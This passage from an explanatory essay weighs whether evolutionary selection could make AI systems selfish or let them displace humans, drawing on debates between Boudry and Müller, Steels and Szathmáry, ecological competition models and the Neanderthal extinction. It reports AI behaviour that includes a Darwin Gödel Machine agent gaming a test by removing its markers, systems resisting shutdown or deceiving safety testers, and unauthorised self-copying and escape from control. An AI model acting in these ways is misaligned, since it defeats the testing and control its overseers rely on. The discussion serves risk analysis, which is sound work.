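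AI systems are also a marginal case. Engineers introduce most of the variation on purpose, often in large leaps. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a new model doesn't inherit its traits from just one or two parents. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw, so GPT-5 didn't arise through competition among slightly altered copies of GPT-4.

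Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development with domestication. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify because most choose their own mates. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and have killed dogs that attacked people or prevented those dogs from breeding. The dogs met all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and became less selfish. Boudry and Friederich warn that being domesticated does not mean being safe. Breeders can also select for aggression, as they did with fighting dogs, and armies may do the same with AI.

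An equation that Hendrycks himself cites supports their point about foresight. In 1970 the American theorist George Price showed that for any trait z

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is its average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring. The first term measures selection. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is an average, E, over all individuals and gives the effect of changes made between one generation and the next.

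Suppose that half of all AI systems accept shutdown and half resist it, and that resisters leave 10 per cent more copies. Selection alone cuts the share that accepts shutdown from 50 to 47.6 per cent in one generation. But if developers retrain one in 22 of the new resisters to accept shutdown, the share stays at 50 per cent. In animals, changes of this kind between generations are usually small, because parents can't redesign their young. AI developers can change a model between generations as much as they know how to, so they can cancel the effect of selection if they can tell which systems need retraining.

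Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a system that knew how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. They answer that it would already have to be selfish to want to hide it, so the objection assumes what it should explain. This answer is only partly convincing, because the first trace of selfishness could come from somewhere else, such as the human writing in a model's training data, and selection would then only have to preserve it. Boudry and Friederich also argue that a Darwinian explanation requires deception to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively.

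Market competition doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But customers may never notice that an AI system has misled them, whereas a plane crash is obvious. Boudry and Friederich themselves list two further differences: AI can go wrong in far more ways than an aircraft, and its makers understand it less well. They reply to the second that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance works, and that their selection still wasn't blind, even though some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

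They concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, the systems would have gone feral, like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. If the copies varied, blind selection could then produce the self-preserving, dominating systems that Hendrycks fears. On this account, however, natural selection takes over only after people have lost control of copying, so it could make a loss of control much harder to reverse but could not cause it.

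Boudry and Friederich also doubt that superintelligent systems would submit to blind evolution when they could design their own successors. A single such system might well avoid it. But if there were several rivals, each could plan only its own design, so selection might still act among them, much as markets eliminate many companies that plan carefully.

### Breeders and ecosystems

On 20 April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by the Hungarian evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels. Its abstract defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes two scenarios, which correspond closely to domestication and going feral. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control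 reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that evolvable AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. In their view, an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need. It could also evolve faster than any organism, because it could inherit what its predecessors had learned and improve itself by design without waiting for lucky mutations. They suggest that the emergence of such AI would be a major evolutionary transition, a change in what evolves and how it passes on information. Open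 Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these transitions in nearly four billion years.

Their chief example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated computer that the American biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Random errors altered some of the copies, and the programs competed for memory and processing time. When memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray rewarded no other behaviour. Before long, programs of 45 instructions appeared that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts evolved resistance to these parasites, and later programs made the parasites use their processing time to copy other programs instead of themselves.

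Tierra shows that parasitism can evolve without anyone intending it, and that open competition needn't favour intelligence. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so programs tended to get shorter over generations, and one descendant needed only 22 instructions. Large AI models would have a similar handicap in the wild, since they need far more storage and computing power than small ones. This fits the comparison with rabies, but it makes the ecosystem scenario a poor model of Hawking's prediction, in which machines displace people because they are better at thinking.

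Ray supplied a program that could copy itself, whereas Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs and let them mutate and interact. Programs that correctly calculated a polynomial, a simple algebraic expression, got more chances to interact. Self-copying and problem-solving evolved together, and rewarding calculation made compact, robust methods of copying appear sooner. Richards acted partly as a breeder by rewarding a skill, but did not design the programs to copy themselves.

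The April paper also describes some techniques as edging towards an ecosystem, above all the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that direct a language model to fix software. It picks one agent, has it rewrite its own code, tests the result and adds the new version to the archive if it still works. Over 80 rounds, with the underlying language model unchanged, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

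Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose both tests and that an agent's scores largely determined whether it had offspring. He is right to call this breeding. But the experiment also produced evidence for the other side, because one agent passed a test set by its human breeders without having the trait they wanted. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

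Cheating could also spread among AI agents that don't reproduce. If one agent in a team cheats at a task and its teammates see it get away with this, they might begin to cheat too.

If AI agents picked up cheating by imitating their teammates, that would be contagion and not yet selection. No agent would be copied more because it cheated, and the models wouldn't change, so a new agent with no cheating teammates would presumably behave as the others did at first. One could treat the cheat itself as the thing that reproduces, with imitation as heredity. Selection would then require some cheats to spread better than others and to pass on whatever made them spread better. It could begin if developers kept the notes of the highest-scoring teams, or trained new models on them, because cheats that nobody caught would then be passed on.

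### Whether breeders can keep control

A popular version of Boudry's criticism, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, appeared in Quillette in May 2026, and he published a condensed version in PNAS in July. The two sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but disagree about whether breeding can gradually turn into blind evolution.

One dispute concerns open models, which anyone can copy and alter. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the April paper argues that when many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform using its model may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without much thought,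 and produced many different breeds. He argues that a variety of breeders should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way. He adds that if someone breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's wish for profit, as with cigarettes.

This reply works better for traits that somebody wants than for traits that nobody chose. Darwin described an intermediate case, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals without intending to change the breed. Similarly, if thousands of users keep whichever assistant is hardest to replace, later assistants may become even harder to remove, although each user only wanted to avoid the trouble of switching.

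The April paper's main objection to the comparison with animals is that farmers selected for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control a cow. AI companies select for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that chess programs have grown stronger for decades without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can't affect anything outside its game. Dogs are better evidence, since people bred them for both usefulness and obedience.

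In breeding, selecting for one trait can change another if the two share causes. Suppose ability and obedience have a correlation of −0.2 among AI systems, and each generation fully inherits its traits. Choosing parents one standard deviation above average in ability then lowers obedience by 0.2 standard deviations per generation. Developers can offset this by also selecting for obedience, but ability will then improve more slowly. If the correlation is zero or positive, selecting for ability does not lower obedience. Boudry cites evidence that newer models do better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they behave as people intend, and concludes that domestication is working.

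Whether that conclusion follows depends on how well tests can detect failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, or phenotype, because they can't predict what a system will do from its internal workings. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a system carrying out a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

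Boudry concedes that this carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders also judged only by behaviour and appearance until very recently. His comparison leaves out that every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, whereas a flaw in one dog affects only that dog and perhaps its puppies. It also leaves out that AI systems may behave differently when tested. Even Richards's tiny programs did this when they were penalised for computing steps. Many evolved to stop early while being checked for correct answers, but to keep running and copy themselves when they met other programs. Stopping early reduced computation and involved no plan to deceive, but the programs' behaviour during the check was still a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

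The two sides also disagree about what deception is. Boudry holds that a deceiver must have something to gain, as a moth's genes do when false eyes on its wings scare off a bird. He argues that a language model has no such stake, because fooling people doesn't affect its future copies. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or training. Boudry is right that most false statements by a chatbot don't affect its reproduction. But a model that misleads its safety testers may be released when an honest one would not be, and in that case deception does affect its future copies. Boudry expects developers to retrain any model they catch deceiving them, but that would not change the models that escape detection.

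### Containment and how near the danger is

Widespread antibiotic use kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, the April paper predicts that imperfect control of evolving AI will select most strongly for whatever escapes that control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper concludes that human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete".

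Suppose, as in the earlier model, that selfish systems have a 10 per cent advantage, and that testers catch half of them. The ratio of selfish to obedient systems is then multiplied by 0.55 each generation, so it shrinks. But suppose one system in a million belongs to an evasive variety that testers catch only 5 per cent of the time. Its ratio to the obedient systems is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, each generation, and it draws level with them after about 314 generations. That takes ten months if the systems copy themselves once a day, but 157 years if people release two generations a year, which gives the testers time to improve their methods repeatedly. Imperfect control is therefore far more dangerous when systems copy themselves than when people release them.

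Control needn't be perfect, however. It has to keep every available variety from reproducing fast enough to replace itself, and a small population may die out before a resistant variety appears. Public health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Boudry, by contrast, mentions smallpox to show how rare eradication is, since it is the only human disease people have eradicated. He expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and be very hard to eradicate. But he predicts a lasting arms race, like the one with computer viruses, in which obedient AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones.

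In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the Chinese city where doctors first identified COVID-19. Boudry called this overblown, because the virus came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, while people have always controlled AI. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them, and that they meant that before the pandemic scientists already knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans, and stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes or could list in advance the ways in which feral AI might cause trouble.

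The reply also cites reports that current AI systems have copied themselves without permission. These reports weaken any claim that feral AI is a remote possibility, but copying meets only part of Lewontin's requirements. The copies would also have to differ in heritable ways, spread at different rates and survive for many generations. Müller and colleagues accept that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

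Because the harm could include the collapse of society, they invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the harm done by forgoing a technology. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His objection counts against stopping AI research in general but has little force against banning the release of self-replicating agents, a narrower measure that he supports.

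A ban of that kind requires a way to recognise the systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, argue that the division into breeders and ecosystems is useful but that regulators need something they can measure. They propose to assess five properties of an AI system together with its tools and surroundings. Applied to three of the cases above, the assessment might look like this:

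| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Open model that users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | Yes | Only within the researchers' procedure | Usually no, users copy it |
| Keeps changes that later versions inherit | Yes | Yes, in its archive | Yes, in published versions |
| Has a source of variation | Copying errors | Rewriting by a language model | Retraining and merging by users |
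| Faces selection | Competition for memory and time | Coding tests that people chose | Popularity with users |
| Can act on the outside world | No | No, it runs in isolation | Depends on the tools users add |

None of the three systems clearly has all five properties. Tierra has no access to the outside world, and the open model usually cannot copy itself. A developer could change either of these without making the system more intelligent, so a test of intelligence alone would miss the change.

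Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which earlier prompts, memories, tools and models each version came from. Agents could be released only if they met explicit limits, including no independent purchase of cloud computing, no unsupervised deployment, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Most of these limits are pass-or-fail, and the letter sets no numerical limit on variation or selection. The rules would be easiest to enforce on large companies. Once people have downloaded an open model, its original developer can't make them keep records or withdraw their copies.

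## What happens to the weaker side in biological competition

Even if AI systems did compete with people, people might not lose. Hawking's final premise is that the side that improves more slowly is superseded, and he offered almost no evidence for it. He described the contest in evolutionary terms, so biology is the obvious place to test the premise. For about a century, ecologists have studied what happens to weaker competitors.

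### Competitive exclusion

In the early 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause kept two single-celled species, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in tubes with a fixed daily ration of bacteria. Each did well alone. When they shared a tube, *P. aurelia* multiplied and *P. caudatum* died out within weeks. But *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, because *P. caudatum* fed mostly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* on yeast at the bottom of the tube. Ecologists call the first result competitive exclusion, meaning that two species limited by exactly the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely.

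Few competitors need exactly the same things. In the 1920s the American Alfred Lotka and the Italian Vito Volterra independently wrote down equations that allow for partial overlap. Applied to humans (H) and AI systems (A), both counted in arbitrary units, they are

growth of H = r₁ × H × (1 − (H + αA) / K₁)

growth of A = r₂ × A × (1 − (A + βH) / K₂).

K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the population of each side that the environment could support if the other were absent. The competition coefficient α measures how much one unit of AI crowds humans, compared with one more unit of humans. If α is 0.3, ten units of AI crowd humans as much as three more units of humans would. β measures the effect of humans on AI in the same way. r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each side multiplies when it has plenty of room.

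Both populations stop changing when

H = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ) and A = (K₂ − βK₁) / (1 − αβ).

Suppose that humans have a capacity of 100 and AI systems a capacity of 200, that α is 0.3 and that β is 0.5. The two sides settle at about 47 units of humans and 176 of AI. Humans lose more than half their numbers but persist indefinitely. They die out if the capacity of AI rises above K₁/α, which is about 333 here. If the two sides' needs do not overlap, humans survive however large the capacity of AI becomes. The next table gives the number of humans left for other values, with β still at 0.5.

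| Capacity of AI | Humans left, α = 0.3 | Humans left, α = 0.1 | Humans left, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 95 | 100 |
| 200 | 47 | 84 | 100 |
| 300 | 12 | 74 | 100 |
| 400 | 0 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the solution. A side that multiplies ten times as fast reaches the final balance sooner, but the balance is the same. In this model, faster improvement in AI can therefore harm humans only by raising AI's capacity or increasing the overlap.

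Hawking still has a good argument. If the capacity of AI keeps doubling, a small overlap delays exclusion without preventing it. From a capacity of 200, AI passes the threshold of 333 in less than one doubling. Cutting the overlap a hundredfold, to 0.003, raises the threshold to about 33,000, but AI reaches that in about seven and a half doublings. At Hawking's rate of one doubling every 18 months, the hundredfold cut delays exclusion by only ten years. However, this assumes that every new unit of AI takes as much of what humans need as the first one did. If AI expanded mainly into things that people have no use for, α would fall as K₂ rose, and the total pressure on humans, αK₂, might not grow at all.

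The equations also oversimplify speed and strength. The American ecologist David Tilman showed that when several species need one scarce resource, the winner is the species that can maintain its numbers at the lowest level of that resource. A slow-growing species can therefore eliminate a fast-growing one that needs more of the resource. Which side is stronger can also depend on the environment. In Thomas Park's experiments with two species of flour beetle, one won in hot, moist conditions and the other in cool, dry ones.

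Weaker competitors can also change what they need. The large ground finch settled on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major in 1982 and ate the big seeds that some of the resident medium ground finches relied on. During a drought in 2004, the residents with the largest beaks starved, and the next generation had smaller beaks on average, better suited to small seeds. The finches reduced this competition by evolving, which humans do slowly, but people can change their diet, work or home within a generation.

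The model also leaves out things that matter for humans and AI, including laws, trade and any way for one side to help the other or attack it directly. Its carrying capacities are fixed, although AI might raise the number of people the world can support. Birth rates have fallen furthest in some of the richest countries, so a shortage of resources doesn't limit the population there.

### Moravec and the mammals of South America

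Two decades before Hawking's interview, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a biological case for displacement in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), where he looked forward to machines free of "the slow pace of human learning and even slower biological evolution". His phrase is close to Hawking's but harder to answer. Moravec counts learning as slow too, so pointing out that humans improve through culture as well as genes does not answer him.

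Moravec's argument reached a wide audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay quotes a passage from Moravec's book *Robot* that begins "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Moravec's example was South America, which he described as populated by marsupials, mammals that raise their young in pouches, until the isthmus of Panama rose and joined it to North America. Placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, then moved in from the north. Moravec thought they had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems, and that they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in a few thousand years.

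Hans Moravec expected superior robots to displace humans in a completely free market by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. He allowed for "some breathing room", since governments can tax the robots' output to support people, perhaps for a long while. Bill Joy nevertheless read him as predicting eventual human extinction and called the passage a "textbook dystopia".

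Moravec's account of South America has not held up well. Many of the continent's native mammals were placentals, including sloths, armadillos, monkeys and several groups of hoofed animals. The exchange was also much slower than he supposed. In *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) collected 325 records of animals, plants and other organisms spreading between the continents. The earliest date from about 23 million years ago, long before the isthmus closed roughly three million years ago. Movement became continuous about 15 million years ago and increased as the climate cooled.

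North American mammals became far more successful in South America than South American mammals did in the north. Palaeontologists used to attribute this mainly to the northern immigrants' ability to diversify into new kinds of animal after they arrived. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, tested that explanation on nearly 20,000 fossil finds, correcting for the much poorer record in the south. They counted genera, which are groups of closely related species, and found that immigrant groups diversified at similar rates on both continents. In the Pleistocene, which began about 2.6 million years ago, genera crossed in each direction at nearly the same rate.

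The difference lay in how many southern natives died out. Between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, South American genera had an extinction rate of 0.32 per million years, compared with 0.18 for North American ones. The number of native genera in the south fell by 52 per cent from its earlier peak. Yet the south then had no more immigrant genera than the north, and the number of immigrant genera in the south quadrupled only later. Most of the loss therefore happened before most of the northern immigrant genera appeared there.

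Carrillo and colleagues list several possible causes of the extinctions. The climate was becoming cooler and drier. In the Pampas of Argentina, where many of the fossils come from, 37 per cent of genera disappeared about 3.3 million years ago, just above a layer with evidence of a meteorite impact. Early immigrants may also have contributed. For the native hoofed animals, the researchers think northern grazers are a less plausible cause than northern predators, which the natives had not evolved alongside. In an interview with Azar (2020), *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, the lead author said he suspected a combination of climate, predators and perhaps disease, and called the old story of less competitive southern mammals "oversimplified".

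Fossil evidence gives little support for competition between South America's *Thylacosmilus atrox*, a relative of the marsupials, and the northern cat *Smilodon*, though these sabre-toothed predators look like the best case for it. Both had enormous upper canines and hunted large plant-eaters. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which their fossils occur, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). *Thylacosmilus* overlapped by only 0.1 with *Smilodon populator*, the more widespread of the two *Smilodon* species in South America. Its overlap with *Smilodon fatalis* was 0.34, but the two probably never met, since *Thylacosmilus* fossils come only from Argentina, where nobody has found *S. fatalis*. *Thylacosmilus* also tolerated a narrower range of climates on most measures, which may have made it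 vulnerable to change. The main comparison rests on only 28 fossils, so it can't rule out competition, but it agrees with other studies in which the southern predators were declining more than ten million years before their group disappeared.

Moravec's favourite example therefore gives little support to his rule. The newcomers may have filled places that others had already left. Some southern mammals also did well in the north. The Virginia opossum, a marsupial with a rather small brain, now lives as far north as Canada.

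### Competition in recent invasions

Modern invasions are easier to study because people have carried thousands of species to new places and recorded what happened to the natives. In a 2003 review, the ecologist Mark Davis found little evidence that competition from introduced species often causes extinction. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reached a similar conclusion about islands in 2008. They found that introduced predators had wiped out many native animals, but competition from introduced plants had wiped out very few native plants. New Zealand had gained about 2,000 foreign plant species, roughly as many as it had native ones, and had lost only three of its native plants.

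Predators are far more dangerous than competitors. In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues linked introduced predators such as cats, rats and foxes to 142 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, or 58 per cent of all modern extinctions in those groups. Humans do much of their damage by killing other species or taking over their habitats. The same year, Sean Maxwell and colleagues examined more than 8,000 threatened or near-threatened species and found that hunting, fishing, logging and similar uses affected 72 per cent of them and farming affected 62 per cent.

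Sax and Gaines warned that the plants may only be dying slowly. A long-lived tree can stand for centuries after its seedlings have stopped surviving, so some surviving natives may already be doomed. Competition can also make a species rare without eliminating it. Grey squirrels from North America, released in Britain from 1876, have replaced native red squirrels across most of England and Wales. In 2003, Daniel Tompkins and colleagues modelled the replacement in Norfolk and found that competition alone could not explain its speed. They had to add a virus that kills reds but does little harm to the greys that carry it. In parts of Ireland the trend has since reversed, because the pine marten, a native predator recovering from centuries of persecution, catches more greys than reds.

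On this evidence, Hawking's anthill analogy describes extinction better than his statement that humans couldn't compete with AI. When people destroy a habitat, it makes no difference how quickly the animals there might have evolved.

### Neanderthals and the large animals

None of these species could think or plan like a human. Neanderthals are a closer parallel. They made tools, used fire and had brains as large as ours, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe. In 2014, Tom Higham and colleagues dated the last Neanderthal sites in Europe and estimated that the two populations overlapped there for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

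William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki applied a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations to this case in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016). In their model, a population's level of culture raises its carrying capacity, and a larger population can maintain more culture. A small group of modern humans with better skills can then grow, improve further and exclude a larger group of Neanderthals, even if both are equally intelligent. This is the closest biological parallel to Hawking's argument, since a lead in one kind of improvement leads to further improvement until the other side is gone. But the lead comes from culture, and neither side has to evolve biologically.

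Other researchers doubt that modern humans needed an advantage. Oren Kolodny and Feldman proposed in 2017 that small bands of Neanderthals and modern humans died out at random, and that neighbours or newcomers from either group took over their territory. More modern humans kept arriving from Africa, but no comparable supply of newcomers replenished the Neanderthals, so the Neanderthals would eventually have died out by chance alone. Krist Vaesen and colleagues calculated in 2019 that there were so few Neanderthals that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck might have wiped them out even without a competitor. By contrast, Axel Timmermann simulated the effects of climate, interbreeding and competition in 2020, and got a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

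Kolodny and Feldman's explanation would be almost as worrying for humans competing with AI as one based on superior ability. It implies that a side with an endless supply of replacements can take over without being better at anything, and factories and data centres can replace machines much faster than families can replace people.

Neanderthals also left descendants. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so modern humans partly absorbed them. AI has no direct equivalent of interbreeding, though Kurzweil's merger of brains and machines would come close.

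The extinction of many large animals during and after the last ice age is a harsher precedent. According to a 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, South America lost 83 per cent of its genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, North America 72 per cent and Africa only 18 per cent. One explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to avoid them, while those elsewhere met skilled hunters for the first time.

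Hunters needn't kill many animals to cause an extinction if the animals breed slowly. If a population of 10,000 can grow by at most 3 per cent a year and people kill 5 per cent, it shrinks by 2 per cent a year and is gone after about 450 years, although no single generation of hunters would have seen a dramatic fall. John Alroy's 2001 simulation of human hunting in North America correctly predicted the survival or extinction of 32 out of 41 large species.

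The rival explanation is climate, since many of the American extinctions coincided with rapid warming and cooling at the end of the ice age. Mathew Stewart and colleagues found in 2021 that the numbers of large North American animals rose and fell with temperature rather than with the number of people. But most of these animals had survived earlier swings in climate. New Zealand is a clearer case because its climate changed little. Polynesians settled there around 1300, and within about 150 years all nine species of moa, the giant flightless birds, were extinct. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that New Zealand then had only about one person per hundred square kilometres.

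People drove the moa extinct by eating them, not by competing with them for food. A predator that uses up its main prey normally starves, which gives the prey a chance to recover, but people could hunt moa until none were left because they also had fish, seals and crops. For the comparison with AI, the important question is whether AI systems could do without people, and that depends on more than how fast they improve.

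### Parasites and arms races

Maarten Boudry draws a more hopeful lesson from biology. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey, so he forecasts a lasting arms race with escaped AI systems. He thinks such systems would end the world only if one of them improved so fast that it won permanently before anyone could respond, which he finds implausible because nothing else in evolution works that way.

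Parasites usually leave some of their hosts alive because they need hosts to spread. Suppose each infected animal in a crowded population infects five others, and the disease spreads in proportion to how crowded the animals are. Once the disease has killed more than four-fifths of them, each infected animal infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies down.

A parasite that can live in several host species can wipe out one of them and still survive. The chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of amphibians, persists in species that tolerate it while it kills those that don't. In 2019, Ben Scheele and colleagues attributed to it the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. The evidence is also biased toward hosts that survived, because parasites that wiped out their hosts long ago have usually left nothing for biologists to find.

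Today's AI systems, if they resemble parasites at all, resemble the kind that needs its host alive, because people build their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centres. An AI that destroyed humanity now would soon stop working. This dependence would protect people less as robots took over the work, so Boudry's precedent is a better guide to the next few years than to the long run.

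Arms races in nature tend to stay balanced when both sides can adapt reasonably quickly. The Australian government released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common because rabbits that lived longer spread the virus further. The rabbits were also evolving resistance. Rabbits can breed before they are a year old, but humans would need centuries for a comparable genetic change and have to rely on medicine and technology for a faster defence.

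Humans have won two arms races against disease outright. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox in the 1970s and rinderpest, a cattle disease, by 2011. Humans could design vaccines and coordinate their use, while the viruses could only evolve. Hawking expected humans to lose a roughly similar contest with AI, so these cases support his argument more than Boudry's.

Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans are an exception because they drove several large animals to extinction, which is the most awkward precedent for his argument. He replies that a uniquely intelligent species was facing "large and dumb animals", whereas an escaped AI would also face tame AI systems working for people. He thus concedes that a large enough gap in intelligence can be fatal. Like Prescott's argument, his reply relies on AI that is both loyal and capable enough.

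### Humans and AI as one individual

Competitors can also end up as parts of the same organism. More than a billion years ago, one microbe began to live inside another, and their descendants became the complex cells of all animals and plants. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a whole that reproduces as a unit. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey proposes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and their AI devices could go through such a transition too.

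Natural selection would have to act on a human and an AI device as a pair, so the pairs would have to meet Lewontin's three conditions. Humans already meet them but their devices don't, though Rainey argues that the devices needn't reproduce by themselves. A law could require every person to carry an AI device and every parent to copy its contents onto each child's device. A child would then inherit both genes and an AI shaped by its parents' lives, and pairs that worked well together would leave more descendants. Parents already do something loosely similar when they hand down phones, apps and subscriptions.

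An experiment with bacteria shows how such a rule can help a weaker competitor survive. Rainey's group mixed red and green strains of the same bacterium in 60 small wells. The green cells grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the researchers picked 30 of the wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked wells at random, green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells with the most even mixture, which looked yellow, both strains survived. Green cells still had the advantage inside each well, but the researchers did not use wells that had lost their red cells to start new ones.

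The researchers had to keep imposing this selection from outside, and Rainey expects that a human version would also need support from laws or customs at first. He thinks the partners would later become so dependent on each other that they no longer needed the rule. He worries that governments or religious groups could use the inherited software to steer people's behaviour.

Time is a serious obstacle to selection on human-AI pairs. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria ten weeks, but 35 human generations would take nearly a thousand years. An AI device could change beyond recognition during a single childhood, so selection would have little time to act on the pair. Rainey expects dependence to develop quickly because AI, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds at once. People could become dependent on their devices this way within a few years, but through learning and habit rather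 than evolution of the pair.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes three routes. In the first, large AI systems that never reproduce change the conditions under which people live and have families. This affects human evolution but creates no new individual, because the combination of people and AI has no offspring. In the second, AI systems that copy themselves, as in the ecosystem scenario, form partnerships with people, and both sides need ways to punish or avoid partners that cheat. The third route involves inherited devices. Rainey also adds a possibility that avoids the wait for children.

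The faster possibility involves companies. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a company much like the original. A company might reproduce this way every few months. Competition could then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most successfully. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

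Rainey and Hochberg presented the general idea to a wider scientific audience in 2025, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* The idea remains speculative, and *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, by the editors of the journal issue in which Rainey first published it, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others it covers. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a pair could count as one individual for evolution without anything like a single mind, which would require further organisation.

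A transition might also be hard to notice as it happened. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Rainey also expects gradual change but finds it less comforting, because people may go on regarding AI as a tool long after it has begun to organise their lives.

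Merging into one individual would not make humans and AI equal partners. In the ancient merger of two microbes, one gave rise to the cell nucleus, which holds most of the genes and controls the rest of the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost nearly all its own genes. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect them. They would survive and remain important, but they would have lost control. Mitochondria have lasted because cells need the energy they supply, and humans would need to offer AI something it couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

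## What happens to the weaker side in economic competition

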